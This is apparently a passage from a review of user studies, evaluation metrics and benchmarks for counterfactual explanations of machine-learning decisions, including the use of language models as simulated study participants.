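Most methods treat a category, such as whether someone has eaten, much like a number, such as body weight. Warren and colleagues tested whether people do the same. Participants judged drivers more accurately when the question concerned gender or stomach fullness than when it concerned weight, drinking time or units of alcohol. They improved between the two phases only on the first two.

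The paper concludes that people understand explanations about categorical features more readily. The data don't establish this, because the advantage for categorical features was about the same in all three groups, including the one that never saw an explanation. People seem to learn the effect of a two-valued feature more easily from examples, regardless of the explanation. The number of possible values may matter more than whether the feature is categorical, since accuracy tended to be lower for features with more values. In the test materials, drinking time had 60 different values and weight had 36.

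The result raises doubts about the assumption that all features are equally easy to understand, but it doesn't yet show that an explanation method should prefer to change categories. To show that, a researcher would have to explain the same decision in two ways, once by changing a category and once by changing a number, and find that people learn more from the category change.

Kirfel and Liefgreen compared features that a person can act on, features that can change but are outside the person's control, and features that can't change. According to Delaney and colleagues' summary, the type of feature affected how good and how comprehensible people found an explanation. That supports methods that forbid changes to features like age, though the evidence is again only people's opinions. Kirfel and Liefgreen also found that the categories were hard to define for real features. For example, someone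 may be able to change jobs in principle but not in practice.

### How people's own counterfactuals differ

Delaney and colleagues instead asked people to produce counterfactuals. They picked 50 handwritten digits that an image classifier had mislabelled, and 42 computer science students edited each one on a screen. The students knew both the correct label and the classifier's label, for example that it had labelled a 5 as a 3, and their task was to help the classifier label the image correctly. Half of them were told to make the smallest possible changes. Five more students did the same task in a pilot with 30 mislabelled doodles of objects such as helicopters and pizzas.

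The researchers then ran four algorithms on the same images. One was Wachter and colleagues' method, which the researchers call Min-Edit. The other three, CEM, VLK and Revise, also use a model of the data to keep the counterfactual realistic. On the digits, people made significantly larger changes than Min-Edit, CEM and VLK, while Revise's changes were closer in size to people's. When asked for the smallest possible changes, people made smaller edits, but these were still much larger than those of the algorithms that aim for minimal changes.

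People also produced clearer examples of the correct class. The classifier's average confidence in the correct label was 0.94 for the human versions of the digits, compared with 0.33 to 0.66 for the algorithms' versions. When the classifier misclassified a helicopter as a mushroom, people drew rotor blades, while the algorithms changed a few pixels in ways that were hard to see.

This is good evidence against the claim that minimal-edit algorithms imitate how people make counterfactuals for images. It is weaker evidence about which explanations people should receive. The students could not see where the classifier's boundary lay, so they had to change the image enough to be safe, whereas an algorithm that can query the classifier does not need that margin. The instruction to help the program also encouraged them to draw a good 5, which is not quite the same as explaining why the program classified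 the image as a 3.

The comparison averaged all the students' edits to each image. This could make the human versions look more typical of their class than any one student's drawing, since individual quirks cancel out. Averaging can't explain the larger changes, though, because an average image is never further from the original than the individual edits are on average.

Most importantly, no participant saw a counterfactual generated by an algorithm. The paper says that people "prefer" explanations based on typical examples, but it measured what they drew, not which explanations they preferred or how well they performed with them. People might learn more from a small edit that shows exactly what caused the classifier's mistake than from the complete redrawing they would make themselves. The players in the alien game did learn more from small changes, though they were choosing leaves, not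 looking at images.

### A single value, a range or several examples

Nearly all methods return a single altered case, such as an income of $35,000. Some newer ones return a range, such as any income between $35,000 and $38,000 with one to two years in the job. With a range, the applicant learns more about where the model's boundary lies, and she may still qualify if she narrowly misses a target.

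In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand and colleagues (2024) compared single counterfactual points with ranges in a study of 252 online participants. People who saw ranges did significantly better on questions about the decision system, felt they understood it better, and were more confident in their answers. The way the explanation was presented affected how long people took to answer, but not how much they understood. This is one of the few comparisons in which the same explanation improved both people's performance and their opinion of how well they understood, and it undermines the assumption that one counterfactual point is enough.

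Röber, Goedhart and colleagues added a feature-importance method and a control group in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (2026). They randomly assigned 236 online workers to one of four conditions: single values from CE-OCL, which finds the closest counterfactual; ranges from a related method, RCE; feature-importance scores from SHAP, which splits a prediction into contributions from each feature; or the control group. The abstract calls this a within-subjects design, but each person saw only one type of explanation. In the first 20 trials, participants saw a house's features, a model's price prediction and their group's explanation, and estimated the true price.

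| Group | Reduction in error compared with no explanation, on a standardised scale | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges (RCE) | 0.164 | Yes |
| Single values (CE-OCL) | 0.123 | No |
| Feature importance (SHAP) | 0.097 | No |

The paper reports no significant differences between the types of explanation, although its abstract says the results "clearly show the superiority" of ranges over the others. Ranges beat single values by only 0.04, and the reported p-values imply a standard error of about 0.07 for each figure. All three types may have helped by a similar, small amount, even though only one had a statistically significant effect.

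Röber and colleagues' assumption that the measure captures understanding is also doubtful. People tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves than when they followed the model, so participants could reduce their error just by moving their estimates towards the model's prediction. In the next 20 trials, participants predicted the model's output without seeing it, and the groups did not differ. In the last 30, they chose whether to let the model estimate the price or do it themselves. The group with ranges chose the model significantly more often than the control group, but only when all the house's features were visible. The ranges may have encouraged people to rely on the model without helping them understand it.

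The evidence for ranges therefore comes mainly from VanNostrand and colleagues' experiment. Showing several separate counterfactuals also has some support. In a laboratory experiment with 112 people, Bove and colleagues (2023) found that showing several counterfactuals instead of one improved both understanding and satisfaction.

In *Comparables XAI*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) used a sequence of counterfactuals to help people estimate a model's valuation of a house. The sequence starts from a similar house with a known value and changes its features step by step until it matches the house in question, showing how the model's estimate changes. People estimated values more accurately with this sequence than with unadjusted examples, a straight-line fit through the examples, or examples adjusted in a straight line. In this study, adding counterfactuals to real examples improved accuracy,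 whereas most other experiments treat the two as alternatives.

### Which methods have met in front of users

Researchers have compared several named counterfactual methods in a single experiment only for images, and the evidence is poor. Akula and colleagues tested their method CoCoX, which highlights the concepts that separate two classes, against CEM, a method called CVE that highlights image regions, and seven methods that don't produce counterfactuals. CoCoX did best on a task about the classifier's predictions and on satisfaction. But Delaney and colleagues point out that the experiment divided 20 experts into ten groups and gave them five test images, so the result for experts with CoCoX comes from ten answers by two people. The 60 non-experts would have been in groups of six.

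Goyal and colleagues, who designed CVE, had earlier tested it with 26 people. Accuracy was 77.8% with CVE, 74.3% with highlighted regions that were not counterfactual, and 71.1% without an explanation, but none of the differences was significant at the usual level. Cai and colleagues tested 1,150 people, but compared types of example rather than algorithms. Participants drew an object, such as an avocado, and a program tried to recognise it. When it failed, seeing other people's drawings of avocados improved participants' understanding of the program, but seeing similar drawings from other classes, such as pears, did not. This result counts against counterfactual examples, although participants could see examples from up to three other classes at once, which may have confused them.

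Results from separate experiments can't replace direct comparisons between methods. CARE and the density-based method from *Capturing Users' Reality* both got better ratings than Wachter and colleagues' method, but from different people answering different questions, so the ratings don't show which of the two is better. Ronckers, Conijn and Snijders (2024) planned a systematic review of user comparisons for all kinds of explanation in *Comparing Implementations of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using End-User Evaluations*. They decided in advance not to pool the results because they expected the experiments to be too different.

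The table covers the nine named or clearly identifiable counterfactual methods in the experiments above. "Wachter" includes the closest counterfactuals in the alien game, which follow the same formulation. "Neighbour" is the nearest unlike neighbour, and "Density" is the method from *Capturing Users’ Reality*. VLK and Revise are missing because participants never saw their output. Each entry gives what the researchers measured, and a dash means none of these experiments compared the pair. Only seven of the 36 pairs have an entry, and three of these come from the experiment with two experts per group.

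| | Wachter | Neighbour | Density | CARE | CEM | CVE | CoCoX | CE-OCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neighbour** | both | | | | | | | |
| **Density** | opinion | – | | | | | | |
| **CARE** | opinion | – | – | | | | | |
| **CEM** | – | – | – | – | | | | |
| **CVE** | – | – | – | – | both | | | |
| **CoCoX** | – | – | – | – | both | both | | |
| **CE-OCL** | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | |
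| **RCE** | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | performance |

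## Whether computed scores match people's judgments

User studies have directly compared few pairs of counterfactual methods, so comparing the rest requires computed scores. The evidence so far suggests that the common scores match people's judgments weakly at best.

### The formulas

Let x be the original case, x′ the counterfactual, and xₖ the value of feature k. Most scores start from one of two distances:

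L1(x, x′) = sum over k of |xₖ − x′ₖ|

L2(x, x′) = square root of the sum over k of (xₖ − x′ₖ)²

Researchers usually rescale the features first, for instance by dividing each by its range. The nearest counterfactual can depend on which of the two distances is used, as in the loan example, because L2 is larger for one large change than for several small ones with the same total.

Sparsity is a simple count:

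changes(x, x′) = number of features k for which xₖ ≠ x′ₖ

Keane and Smyth define coverage for a dataset C of past cases. Let explains(c, c′) be true if c′ is an acceptable counterfactual for c. Then

covered(C) = all cases c in C for which some other case c′ in C makes explains(c, c′) true

coverage(C) = |covered(C)| / |C|

Their own test of acceptability is a limit of two changed features, but the equations work with any other test.

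The Local Outlier Factor (LOF) is a common way to detect out-of-distribution counterfactuals. It compares how crowded the data are around a point a with how crowded they are around its k nearest neighbours in the training data:

reach(a, b) = the larger of d(a, b) and the distance from b to its own kth nearest neighbour

density(a) = 1 / (average of reach(a, b) over the k nearest neighbours b of a)

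LOF(a) = (average density of the k nearest neighbours of a) / density(a)

A value near 1 means the point fits with its neighbours, while a value of 5 means the data around the neighbours are five times as dense as the data around the point. Someone still has to decide how high a value must be to count as too high. A one-class support vector machine, another common tool, instead learns a boundary around the training data and flags whatever falls outside it.

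Relative distance compares a method's output with real cases:

relative distance = (mean distance from x to the generated counterfactual) / (mean distance from x to its nearest unlike neighbour)

A value below 1 means that the method finds closer counterfactuals than the dataset contains.

In their 2021 survey, Keane and colleagues proposed proximity, sparsity, coverage and relative distance as a standard set of scores. They wanted researchers to report both L1 and L2 distances until someone finds out which is closer to people's sense of distance. For sparsity, they asked for the number of counterfactuals with one, two, three, four and five changes, because an average can hide how the changes are distributed. They paired coverage with the local outlier factor (LOF) so that researchers would count bad counterfactuals as well as good ones. They proposed no score for whether a method changes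 the right features, since researchers would first have to agree, for each dataset, on which features a person can change. They said the assumption behind relative distance, that a counterfactual closer than any real case is better for people, still needed testing.

### A brain signal with an excellent score

The EEG recording from the same survey shows that these scores can mislead. For this one recording, the synthetic counterfactual has a relative distance of 3.88 / 38.29, or about 0.10, which looks excellent. It also scores better than the real recording on proximity and sparsity, yet a one-class support vector machine classed it as out-of-distribution.

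Coverage would not settle the matter. If every time point in a recording counts as a feature, a limit of two changed features would probably rule out both counterfactuals.

Picking the best method overall requires deciding how much extra distance is acceptable to keep a counterfactual in distribution. The formulas can't settle this, because the answer depends on how the explanation helps people. Rejecting every out-of-distribution counterfactual isn't clearly right, since players of the alien-feeding game learned more from the closest counterfactuals than from ones restricted to the training data.

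### Judging a method by what it optimises

Domnich and colleagues note that researchers often use the same score to generate counterfactuals and to evaluate them. For example, Wachter and colleagues' method minimises distance, so it will nearly always score better on L1 distance than the density-based method from *Capturing Users' Reality*, which will nearly always score better on density. A researcher could predict both results from the methods' objectives without generating any explanations.

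Such a comparison can reveal that a search got stuck or stopped too early, because the method will score poorly on the quantity it was supposed to minimise. But a good score shows only that the search worked. Switching to a score that neither method optimises helps only partly, because many scores overlap. For example, a method that minimises L1 distance will usually have a low L2 distance too, and tends to change few features. Researchers have to compare the score with people's answers to find out whether a lower distance makes an explanation better.

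### Seven scores and 167 people

Liedeker and colleagues compared seven computed scores with people's judgments. Besides the mushroom and heart-disease models, they used a model that sorts people into seven weight categories by their eating habits and physical condition. One published method generated all the counterfactuals by searching for cases close to both the original and a typical member of the wanted class. The researchers selected 85 valid counterfactuals: 30 for mushrooms, 30 for obesity, and all 25 the method found for heart disease. For variety, they grouped counterfactuals with similar scores and sampled from every group.

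Each of 167 online participants rated 12 counterfactuals, so every counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings. Participants saw the original and altered cases side by side, with the changes highlighted. They rated whether the model's predicted class was accurate, and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The printed scale ran from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"). People who answered one question favorably tended to answer the others favorably too, so the researchers averaged the five answers into a single quality rating.

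Two of the seven scores were the number of changes and L1 distance. The table gives the other five.

| Score | Formula | What it should capture |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | Average L1 distance from x′ to its five nearest training cases | Resemblance to the training data |
| Diversity | Average of 1 − NMI over all pairs of changed features; NMI is 0 for unrelated features and 1 for features that fully determine each other | Whether the changes are independent of one another |
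| Oracle score | P₁ × P₂, the probabilities that the model and a second, separately trained model assign to the wanted class | Whether another model would agree |
| Trust score | D(other) / D(wanted), where D is the average L1 distance from x′ to its three nearest training cases in a class, and "other" is the closest of the remaining classes | Whether x′ lies clearly inside the wanted class |
| Completeness | Importance of the changed features among the model's top five, divided by the importance of all five (importance from SHAP) | Whether the changes involve what mattered to the model |

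The trust score, which does not measure how much people trust an explanation, was the only score that correlated significantly with the quality rating across all 85 counterfactuals (r = 0.307, p = 0.004). This correlation accounts for about 9% of the variation in ratings. The other six correlations were between −0.1 and 0.1, but with 85 counterfactuals, a true correlation of up to about 0.3 could produce such a result.

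The overall figures hide larger correlations within individual datasets.

| Dataset | Clearest correlations with ratings |
|---|---|
| Mushrooms | Number of changes, L1 distance, closeness and diversity: −0.38 to −0.64 |
| Obesity | Diversity, trust score and completeness: 0.37 to 0.52 |
| Heart disease | None significant |

Diversity has a negative correlation for mushrooms and a positive one for obesity, so increasing it would probably please one group of users and displease the other. These opposite signs also cancel out when the datasets are pooled, which partly explains why the overall correlations are so small. The four mushroom results are weaker evidence than they appear because they are not independent. All the mushroom features are categories, such as smell or cap colour. If the researchers measured distance on the encoded data, every changed category adds the same amount, so L1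 distance is just another count of the changes.

### Which way the preferences ran

Liedeker and colleagues conclude from the negative correlations that people preferred fewer and smaller changes to the mushrooms. But 1 was the best answer on the printed scale. If the researchers used the answers as printed, a negative correlation means that counterfactuals with more changes got lower numbers, and so better ratings. The correlations support their conclusion only if they reversed the scale before calculating them, and they never say they did.

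The average ratings, at least, do not appear to be reversed. The overall average was 2.10, and understandability had the lowest average of the five questions, at 1.87. On the printed scale, where lower numbers are better, people were mildly positive and rated the explanations better for understandability than for satisfaction. On a reversed scale, they would have been mostly negative, and understandability would have been the explanations' worst quality. The printed scale is much more believable. In Domnich and colleagues' data, for instance, understandability got by far the highest ratings.

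The researchers may still have reversed the answers for the correlations alone. If they didn't, every stated preference flips. People would have preferred more changes to the mushrooms, which would fit the earlier finding that people like two or three changes better than one, and less comprehensive explanations for obesity. The one significant overall result would mean that counterfactuals with a higher trust score got worse ratings. Until the researchers clarify the coding, readers can't tell the direction of any preference from this experiment. The size of the correlations and the change of sign between datasets are the same either way.

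### Whether several scores work better together

A score that fails to predict people's ratings on its own might still help in combination with others. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations of the seven scores with five kinds of predictive model. They measured success by R² on counterfactuals left out of training. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, 0 means no better than always guessing the average rating, and a negative value means worse than that.

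Most of the predictions were worse than guessing the average. The mean R² was −1.25 for linear regression and −0.47 for random forests, the most successful type of model. In the researchers' example, satisfaction ratings for heart disease, random forests beat the average with 95 of the 127 combinations of scores, but only barely (a mean R² of 0.07). The best combination used three scores and reached 0.33, and predictions got worse with more than three or four. The 0.33 overstates how well the scores predict satisfaction, since the best of 127 results will partly reflect luck.

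The sample is too small to support the researchers' reading of this result as a sign that the scores don't complement one another. For heart disease, each model learned from 20 counterfactuals and predicted the remaining five. Even if the seven scores together explained 30% of the variation in ratings, a linear regression fitted to 20 cases would, under standard assumptions, have an expected R² of about −0.15 on new cases, because it would fit so much noise. With so few cases, adding predictors often makes predictions worse even when each predictor contains some information.

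The correlations are better evidence than the predictions, but they also have limits. Within one dataset, the experiment had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, and a much lower chance of detecting a moderate one. Liedeker and colleagues argue that a score good enough to replace people would show a large correlation. That is reasonable, but a large correlation could have been hidden because average quality ratings varied little between counterfactuals, with a standard deviation of only 0.22 on the four-point scale, and individual raters often disagreed. If the differences between those averages were mostly noise, no score could correlate strongly with them.

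All 85 counterfactuals also came from one method, which is designed to keep them close to the original and typical of the wanted class. A score that fails to separate these fairly similar explanations might still separate a decent method from a terrible one. The experiment is therefore strongest as evidence against using the scores for fine distinctions, such as ranking one method above another because its average distance is slightly lower.

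### Distance and the willingness to act

*Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* (Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima, 2024) tested L1 distance and the number of changes in a more realistic setting. The researchers asked 362 people in Japan who were interested in a car loan to imagine applying for one and submit a profile with 16 features, such as education, job level and hours of telework. All of them later received a refusal and five plans for getting approval, each based on another person's profile. The researchers chose one plan for its small number of changes, one for its small distance and three at random.

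Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether each plan reasonably explained the refusal and whether they would carry it out. After the researchers removed plans with changes that participants called impossible, 1,738 evaluations remained.

Neither score was related to whether people found the explanation reasonable. Some participants were suspicious of small changes. One, whose plan only changed a junior college degree to a university degree, commented "That's it?" and rated it 2. Another, whose plan had ten changes, including a move from employee to company president, rated it 7 because the other person's career was so different.

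People were most willing to act when the changes were smallest. Their willingness fell as distance increased, then levelled off. A low distance may therefore identify an easy plan, but the difference in distance between two demanding plans is a poor guide to which one people would follow.

The result about reasonable explanations is based on plans that were not valid counterfactuals for the imaginary lender's rule. The lender refused everybody because the loan came to a third of their income and the limit was a quarter. The plans came from people with higher incomes, but income did not appear in the profiles, and more telework would not have changed the decision. Participants who doubted that a tiny change would have got them the loan were right. People might judge small changes differently if those changes did reverse the decision.

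*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* later cited the experiment as showing that people gave poor ratings to counterfactuals with low distance and few changes. That overstates the result, since people were most willing to carry out these plans.

### Ratings that predict other ratings

Other researchers study which qualities make people satisfied with a counterfactual before working out how to compute them. Domnich and colleagues wrote 30 scenarios based on the output of counterfactual algorithms and made some deliberately poor, for example by advising a person to change their age. They had 206 people rate each scenario for overall satisfaction and seven other qualities, then excluded ten people for careless answers.

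In their 2025 analysis of these ratings, Domnich and colleagues predicted each person's satisfaction from the same person's other seven ratings. A linear regression had an R² of about 0.76, or 0.72 on scenarios not used to fit it. The strongest predictors were feasibility (whether the changes are realistic) and trust (whether they would bring about the wanted outcome). With the other ratings held constant, one extra point on either went with about 0.36 points more satisfaction, compared with 0.17 for completeness, the next strongest. Without feasibility and trust, R² fell to 0.58.

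These predictions are far better than Liedeker and colleagues', but the task was much easier. People who like an explanation tend to rate everything about it highly, and some of the questions nearly repeat each other. For satisfaction, participants judged whether the scenario "effectively explains how to reach a different outcome", and for trust, whether the suggested changes would achieve that outcome. The scenarios also varied widely in quality. Their average satisfaction ratings had a standard deviation of 1.11 on a six-point scale, so there was much more variation to predict than in Liedeker and colleagues' experiment.

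The analysis helps designers decide what to compute, but it doesn't replace a user study, since somebody still has to ask people how feasible an explanation is. Distance can't measure feasibility, because two applicants with identical files would get the same distance even if one has just been offered a promotion and the other is caring for a sick parent.

There may also be no single formula that suits everyone, because raters fell into groups with different rating habits. These groups differed in medical background and machine learning experience, but the evidence for both differences is weak. The researchers tested six traits, and neither difference would remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

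### Scores built from people's choices

*Designing User-Centric Metrics* takes individual differences as its starting point and gives every person their own distance:

weighted distance(x, x′) = sum over k of wₖ · |xₖ − x′ₖ| / rangeₖ

The weight wₖ reflects how hard the person finds it to change feature k. If all the weights are 1, the formula gives the L1 distance on rescaled features.

The researchers first set the weights themselves. They showed 20 online workers 20 refused loan applications, each with two counterfactuals, one closer on unweighted distance and the other closer on weighted distance. Participants chose the one closer on unweighted distance about 64% of the time, so the researchers' guesses about what people find difficult did worse than using no weights. One participant, for example, would rather move from the private sector to a government job than ask for a smaller loan.

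In the main experiment, 41 people each took part in two interviews of about an hour. In the first interview, they made 25 choices between pairs of counterfactuals, and the researchers used these to estimate personal weights with a Bradley–Terry model. This model gives every feature a strength β, so that

probability of preferring to change feature i over feature j = exp(βᵢ) / (exp(βᵢ) + exp(βⱼ))

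The weight of a feature is wₖ = −βₖ, so the features that a person is happiest to change get the lowest weights. The probabilities depend only on differences between strengths, so adding the same number to every strength leaves them unchanged, but it does change the weighted distances. A designer who uses this method therefore has to set the zero point by some other rule.

In the second interview, the researchers showed participants 15 pairs of counterfactuals, chosen so that plain distance favoured one and the participant's personal weights favoured the other. On average, participants preferred the one their personal weights favoured 80% of the time. This is good evidence that people differ in systematic ways that plain distance misses. Because of how the pairs were chosen, the 80% figure does not mean that plain distance is wrong that often in ordinary cases. The same caution applies to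 the 64% from the pilot.

People also had limits on the changes they would accept. One would not consider any plan that required a credit score above 780, and another ruled out raising their income by more than 20% because that would mean changing jobs. Rounding the targets made no difference to participants, who were as willing to accept $5,257.29 as $5,500.

The researchers combined the two findings into a two-step model. A person first rejects any counterfactual that exceeds one of their limits, then picks the remaining one with the lowest weighted distance. The model predicted 27 of 32 choices correctly (84%). With so few choices, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 93%. The researchers acknowledge that they developed and tested the model on the same participants, so it may do worse on new ones.

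Personal scores are harder to use than a fixed formula when comparing methods. A bank would need to collect choices from a sample of applicants, calculate each person's weighted distance for every method's output, and average the results. For a single applicant, the paper also suggests a simpler option, in which she states her limits when she applies and the method respects them. Either way, the score captures which counterfactual people would choose but not whether they have understood the model, so an auditor or a regulator would need something else.

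### Language models as simulated participants

Some researchers have asked language models to answer as participants would, as an alternative to choosing between formulas and people. The early results are now mainly of historical interest. In 2024, Domnich and colleagues had models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3 classify the average human ratings of their scenarios as low, medium or high. Without extra training, the best model was right 63% of the time, against 33% for random guessing. Training on some of the human ratings raised accuracy to 85%, or 81% on new scenarios. The 81% is an average over eight qualities, and the same model was right only half the time on trust, one of the two best predictors of satisfaction.

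In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) replaced the participants in one of Celar and Byrne's experiments with seven language models. The two best models reproduced six of nine statistical results. They matched people best when predicting a simulated app's decisions and worst when stating their confidence.

In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) tested 14 models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.8 Opus, on adaptations of five user studies. They expected the models only to put the types of explanation in the same order as people did, not to reproduce people's scores. Averaged over models and studies, the rank correlation was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

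Only two of the five studies concern counterfactuals, and both are weaker tests than this average suggests. One is Warren and colleagues' drink-driving experiment, which Kenny and colleagues rebuilt with invented data in case the models had already learned the formula for blood alcohol. Eight of the 14 models put counterfactual explanations first, causal explanations next and no explanation last, as in the original results. But three conditions have only six possible orders, so a random order would match one time in six. The original experiment also found no significant difference between counterfactual and causal explanations, so this order may not be right for people.

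The other study is Tominaga and colleagues' car-loan experiment. Kenny and colleagues couldn't obtain the original materials, so they generated 200 new plans and asked the models how willing they would be to carry them out. Although the question was whether models could replace computed scores such as L1 distance, they compared the answers with L1 distance rather than with human ratings. All 14 models gave lower ratings to more distant plans, with correlations from 0.15 to 0.76. People's willingness, however, stopped falling once plans became demanding, and distance was unrelated to whether they found an explanation reasonable (a result that Kenny and colleagues leave out of their summary). A model with a correlation of 0.76 might therefore resemble people less than one with a lower correlation.

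Kenny and colleagues also explain when a simulated ranking can be trusted. Let μ(A) and μ(B) be people's average results with explanations A and B, and let ε(A) and ε(B) be the language model's errors in estimating them. The model is certain to get the order right if

|ε(A) − ε(B)| < |μ(A) − μ(B)|

When two explanation methods are compared, errors that affect both equally cancel out. Unequal errors can also leave the ranking unchanged if the gap between the methods is large enough. Suppose people answer 70% of questions correctly with one counterfactual method and 60% with another. A language model that underestimates the first score by five points and predicts the second exactly will still rank the methods correctly. If people's scores were 70% and 68%, the same errors would reverse the order.

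Kenny and colleagues find simulated rankings most reliable when the types of explanation are clearly different and the effects are large. Two counterfactual methods usually don't meet these conditions, because their outputs look alike and the difference in people's performance is likely to be small. Newer models aren't clearly better. GPT-5 mini had the highest overall correlation, at 0.88, while GPT-5.5 had 0.71 and Claude 4.8 Opus had 0.61, about the same as the much older GPT-4o mini. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this order is uncertain.

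Another weakness of strong models as stand-ins for people is that they may not need the explanation. In one of Kenny and colleagues' text tasks, the models did so well without explanations that there was little room for improvement. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) also warns that language models can bypass explanations when they simulate a user. A confusing counterfactual could then score well because the model worked out the answer by itself, which a refused loan applicant might not be able to do.

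Kenny and colleagues recommend simulated participants to supplement user studies, for instance to narrow a list of candidate methods before testing the best ones on people. That seems sensible as long as the designer has not already tuned the methods to get high ratings from the simulator. Domnich and colleagues warn that optimising explanations for a language model's ratings may produce explanations that rate well but don't suit the user. The simulator's rating would then be circular, like an L1 distance reported for a method that minimises L1 distance.

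## Computational comparisons of counterfactual methods

Computed scores can show that a method fails half the time, takes ten minutes to produce one explanation, or generates counterfactuals that require a change of age, even if the scores reveal little about users. Since 2021, researchers have built several libraries that run many counterfactual methods on the same data and calculate the same scores for each. So far, no method has had the best result on every score.

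### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Designers usually publish a new method with scores from their own experiment. Readers can't compare the scores in two such papers unless the experiments had the same set-up.

Comparisons differ in which features they allow a method to change. At the bank where the MAD of income is $5,000, the loan applicant's nearest counterfactual is six more months in her job, at a distance of 0.50. If a researcher forbids changes to time in the job, the nearest one is $5,000 more income, at a distance of 1.00. The same method would then score twice as badly on proximity, although it found the nearest permitted counterfactual both times.

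Preprocessing also affects how many changes a counterfactual appears to make. Most models need numerical inputs, so researchers convert categories such as "rents" and "owns" to numbers. Many give each category its own column, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. Moving from renting to owning is then two changes if researchers count columns, but one if they count the original features.

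The model being explained can make an even bigger difference. In *CARLA*, Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues (2021) used Wachter and colleagues' method to find changes that would make a model predict a high income from census data. The method always succeeded with a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features, and took 0.03 seconds on average. With a small neural network, it succeeded in half the cases and took almost 16 seconds.

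Averages can also mislead when methods fail on different cases. Suppose one method finds counterfactuals for all 100 refused applicants, at an average distance of 2, and another finds them only for the 20 who nearly qualified, at an average distance of 1. The second method looks better on proximity, even if the first found closer counterfactuals for those same 20.

In a fair comparison, researchers give every method the same data, preprocessing, trained model, cases to explain and list of changeable features, and score the results with the same formulas. They also choose each method's settings with equal care, because a search that stops too early can make a good method look poor.

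### The first libraries and benchmarks

CARLA is an open-source library that began with 11 methods. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested them on three datasets (income, reoffending and credit), using a logistic regression and a neural network as the models. They also listed features that no method should change, such as age and sex.

Among the methods that treat features as independent, DiCE and two versions of AR changed the fewest features, while CEM made the smallest total changes. Growing Spheres, which tries random points further and further from the original, was the fastest.

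The other methods either learn which features go together in the data or pick real cases from it. Their counterfactuals were more often surrounded by people with the desired outcome. But on the census data, these methods changed an average of 1.2 to 1.8 of the three forbidden features (age, sex and race). High earners probably differ from low earners in age, so a method that imitates real high earners will tend to change age.

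Pawelczyk and colleagues also found other researchers' code hard to reuse. Many repositories contained little more than installation notes and commands for repeating the original experiments.

Mazzine and Martens (2021), in *A Framework and Benchmarking Study for Counterfactual Generating Methods on Tabular Data*, compared ten approaches on 22 datasets using nine scores. *counterfactuals* (2023), which presents an R package, ran its benchmark on five datasets and also examined how running time grows with the number of cases and features.

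A benchmark published with a 2022 literature review covered four datasets and two types of model, and again no method had every desirable property. One of its examples is a refused applicant from a German credit dataset. Several methods found that the model would have approved the loan if the applicant had not had a telephone. This counterfactual is valid, and it gets an excellent sparsity score because it changes only one feature. DiCE's suggestions included changing the applicant's age from 24 to 35.

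CEM and the method of Wachter and colleagues found no counterfactual for this applicant, and they often failed on other cases too. But in CARLA's results for income and credit data, CEM always succeeded. The two experiments used different data, code and settings, and the published scores can't show which of these caused the difference in CEM's results.

### CEL: 14 methods on 18 datasets

A much newer comparison, *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, July 2026), presents a library with 14 methods and 18 datasets. Thirteen datasets are for classification, where the model picks a category, and five are for regression, where it predicts a number. The researchers used a linear model and a neural network for each type of task.

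They divided each dataset into five parts, trained the models on four and explained cases from the fifth, repeating this until every part had served as the test set. They compared the methods without human participants, using the same splits, models and preprocessing for each.

The main figure compares seven methods that explain one case at a time, on seven classification datasets. CADEX adapts a technique for fooling classifiers, DiCE searches for several different counterfactuals, and CEGP guides its search towards typical members of the target class. CCHVAE, PPCEF and Artelt (named after its designer) use statistical models of the data to keep counterfactuals realistic. SACE, which Furman and colleagues credit to Keane and Smyth, uses past cases.

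| Score | Best results | Weaker results |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Most methods perfect; CCHVAE and PPCEF the most consistent | CADEX moderate on data that mix numbers and categories; Artelt the most variable |
| Proximity | CADEX, then PPCEF and CCHVAE | SACE, by a wide margin |
| Sparsity | DiCE, then CEGP and CADEX | – |
| Plausibility (similarity to the training data) | PPCEF and CCHVAE | DiCE and CADEX |
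| Average running time | CCHVAE (11.7 seconds), then CADEX | CEGP (474.4 seconds) |

No method performs best on every measure. CADEX stays closest to the original case, but its counterfactuals look less like the training data. CEGP changes few features but takes about 40 times as long as CCHVAE. Furman and colleagues also conclude that SACE stays closest to the data. They presumably used a different measure from the one in the table, since PPCEF and CCHVAE score best on that one.

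The main figure leaves out two of the best-known methods, CEM and the method by Wachter and colleagues. Furman and colleagues mention in their conclusion that Wachter and colleagues' method takes under a second and finds close counterfactuals that may not resemble the data. They don't discuss how CEM performed.

PPCEF's plausibility result is partly circular. The method searches for counterfactuals that have a high probability density under a normalizing flow, a type of statistical model, and CEL also uses the density from a normalizing flow to score plausibility. Two of CEL's four authors also helped design PPCEF. PPCEF did well on validity and proximity too, so its good results don't depend on the plausibility score alone.

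Furman and colleagues average their results over the two models, which would hide a gap like the one Pawelczyk and colleagues found between logistic regression and a neural network. They also tested only one pair of categories in datasets with more than two.

In the regression tests, each method had to raise the model's prediction by a fifth of the full range. Furman and colleagues prefer Wachter and colleagues' method to the only alternative, CEARM, because it was about nine times faster and its counterfactuals were more plausible. But both methods missed the target by about 0.1 on average. If this error is on the same 0-to-1 scale as the data, it is about half the requested increase.

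CEL also includes methods that look for one explanation for everybody. AReS looks for a single fixed change, such as "$5,000 more income". On the Adult dataset, a version of the census data in CARLA, its validity was only 0.17, so the change worked for about one person in six. GLOBE-CE and GLANCE instead find a common direction and let the amount vary. For example, every applicant might need to earn more, but one by $2,000 and another by $10,000. Their validity was perfect or nearly perfect.

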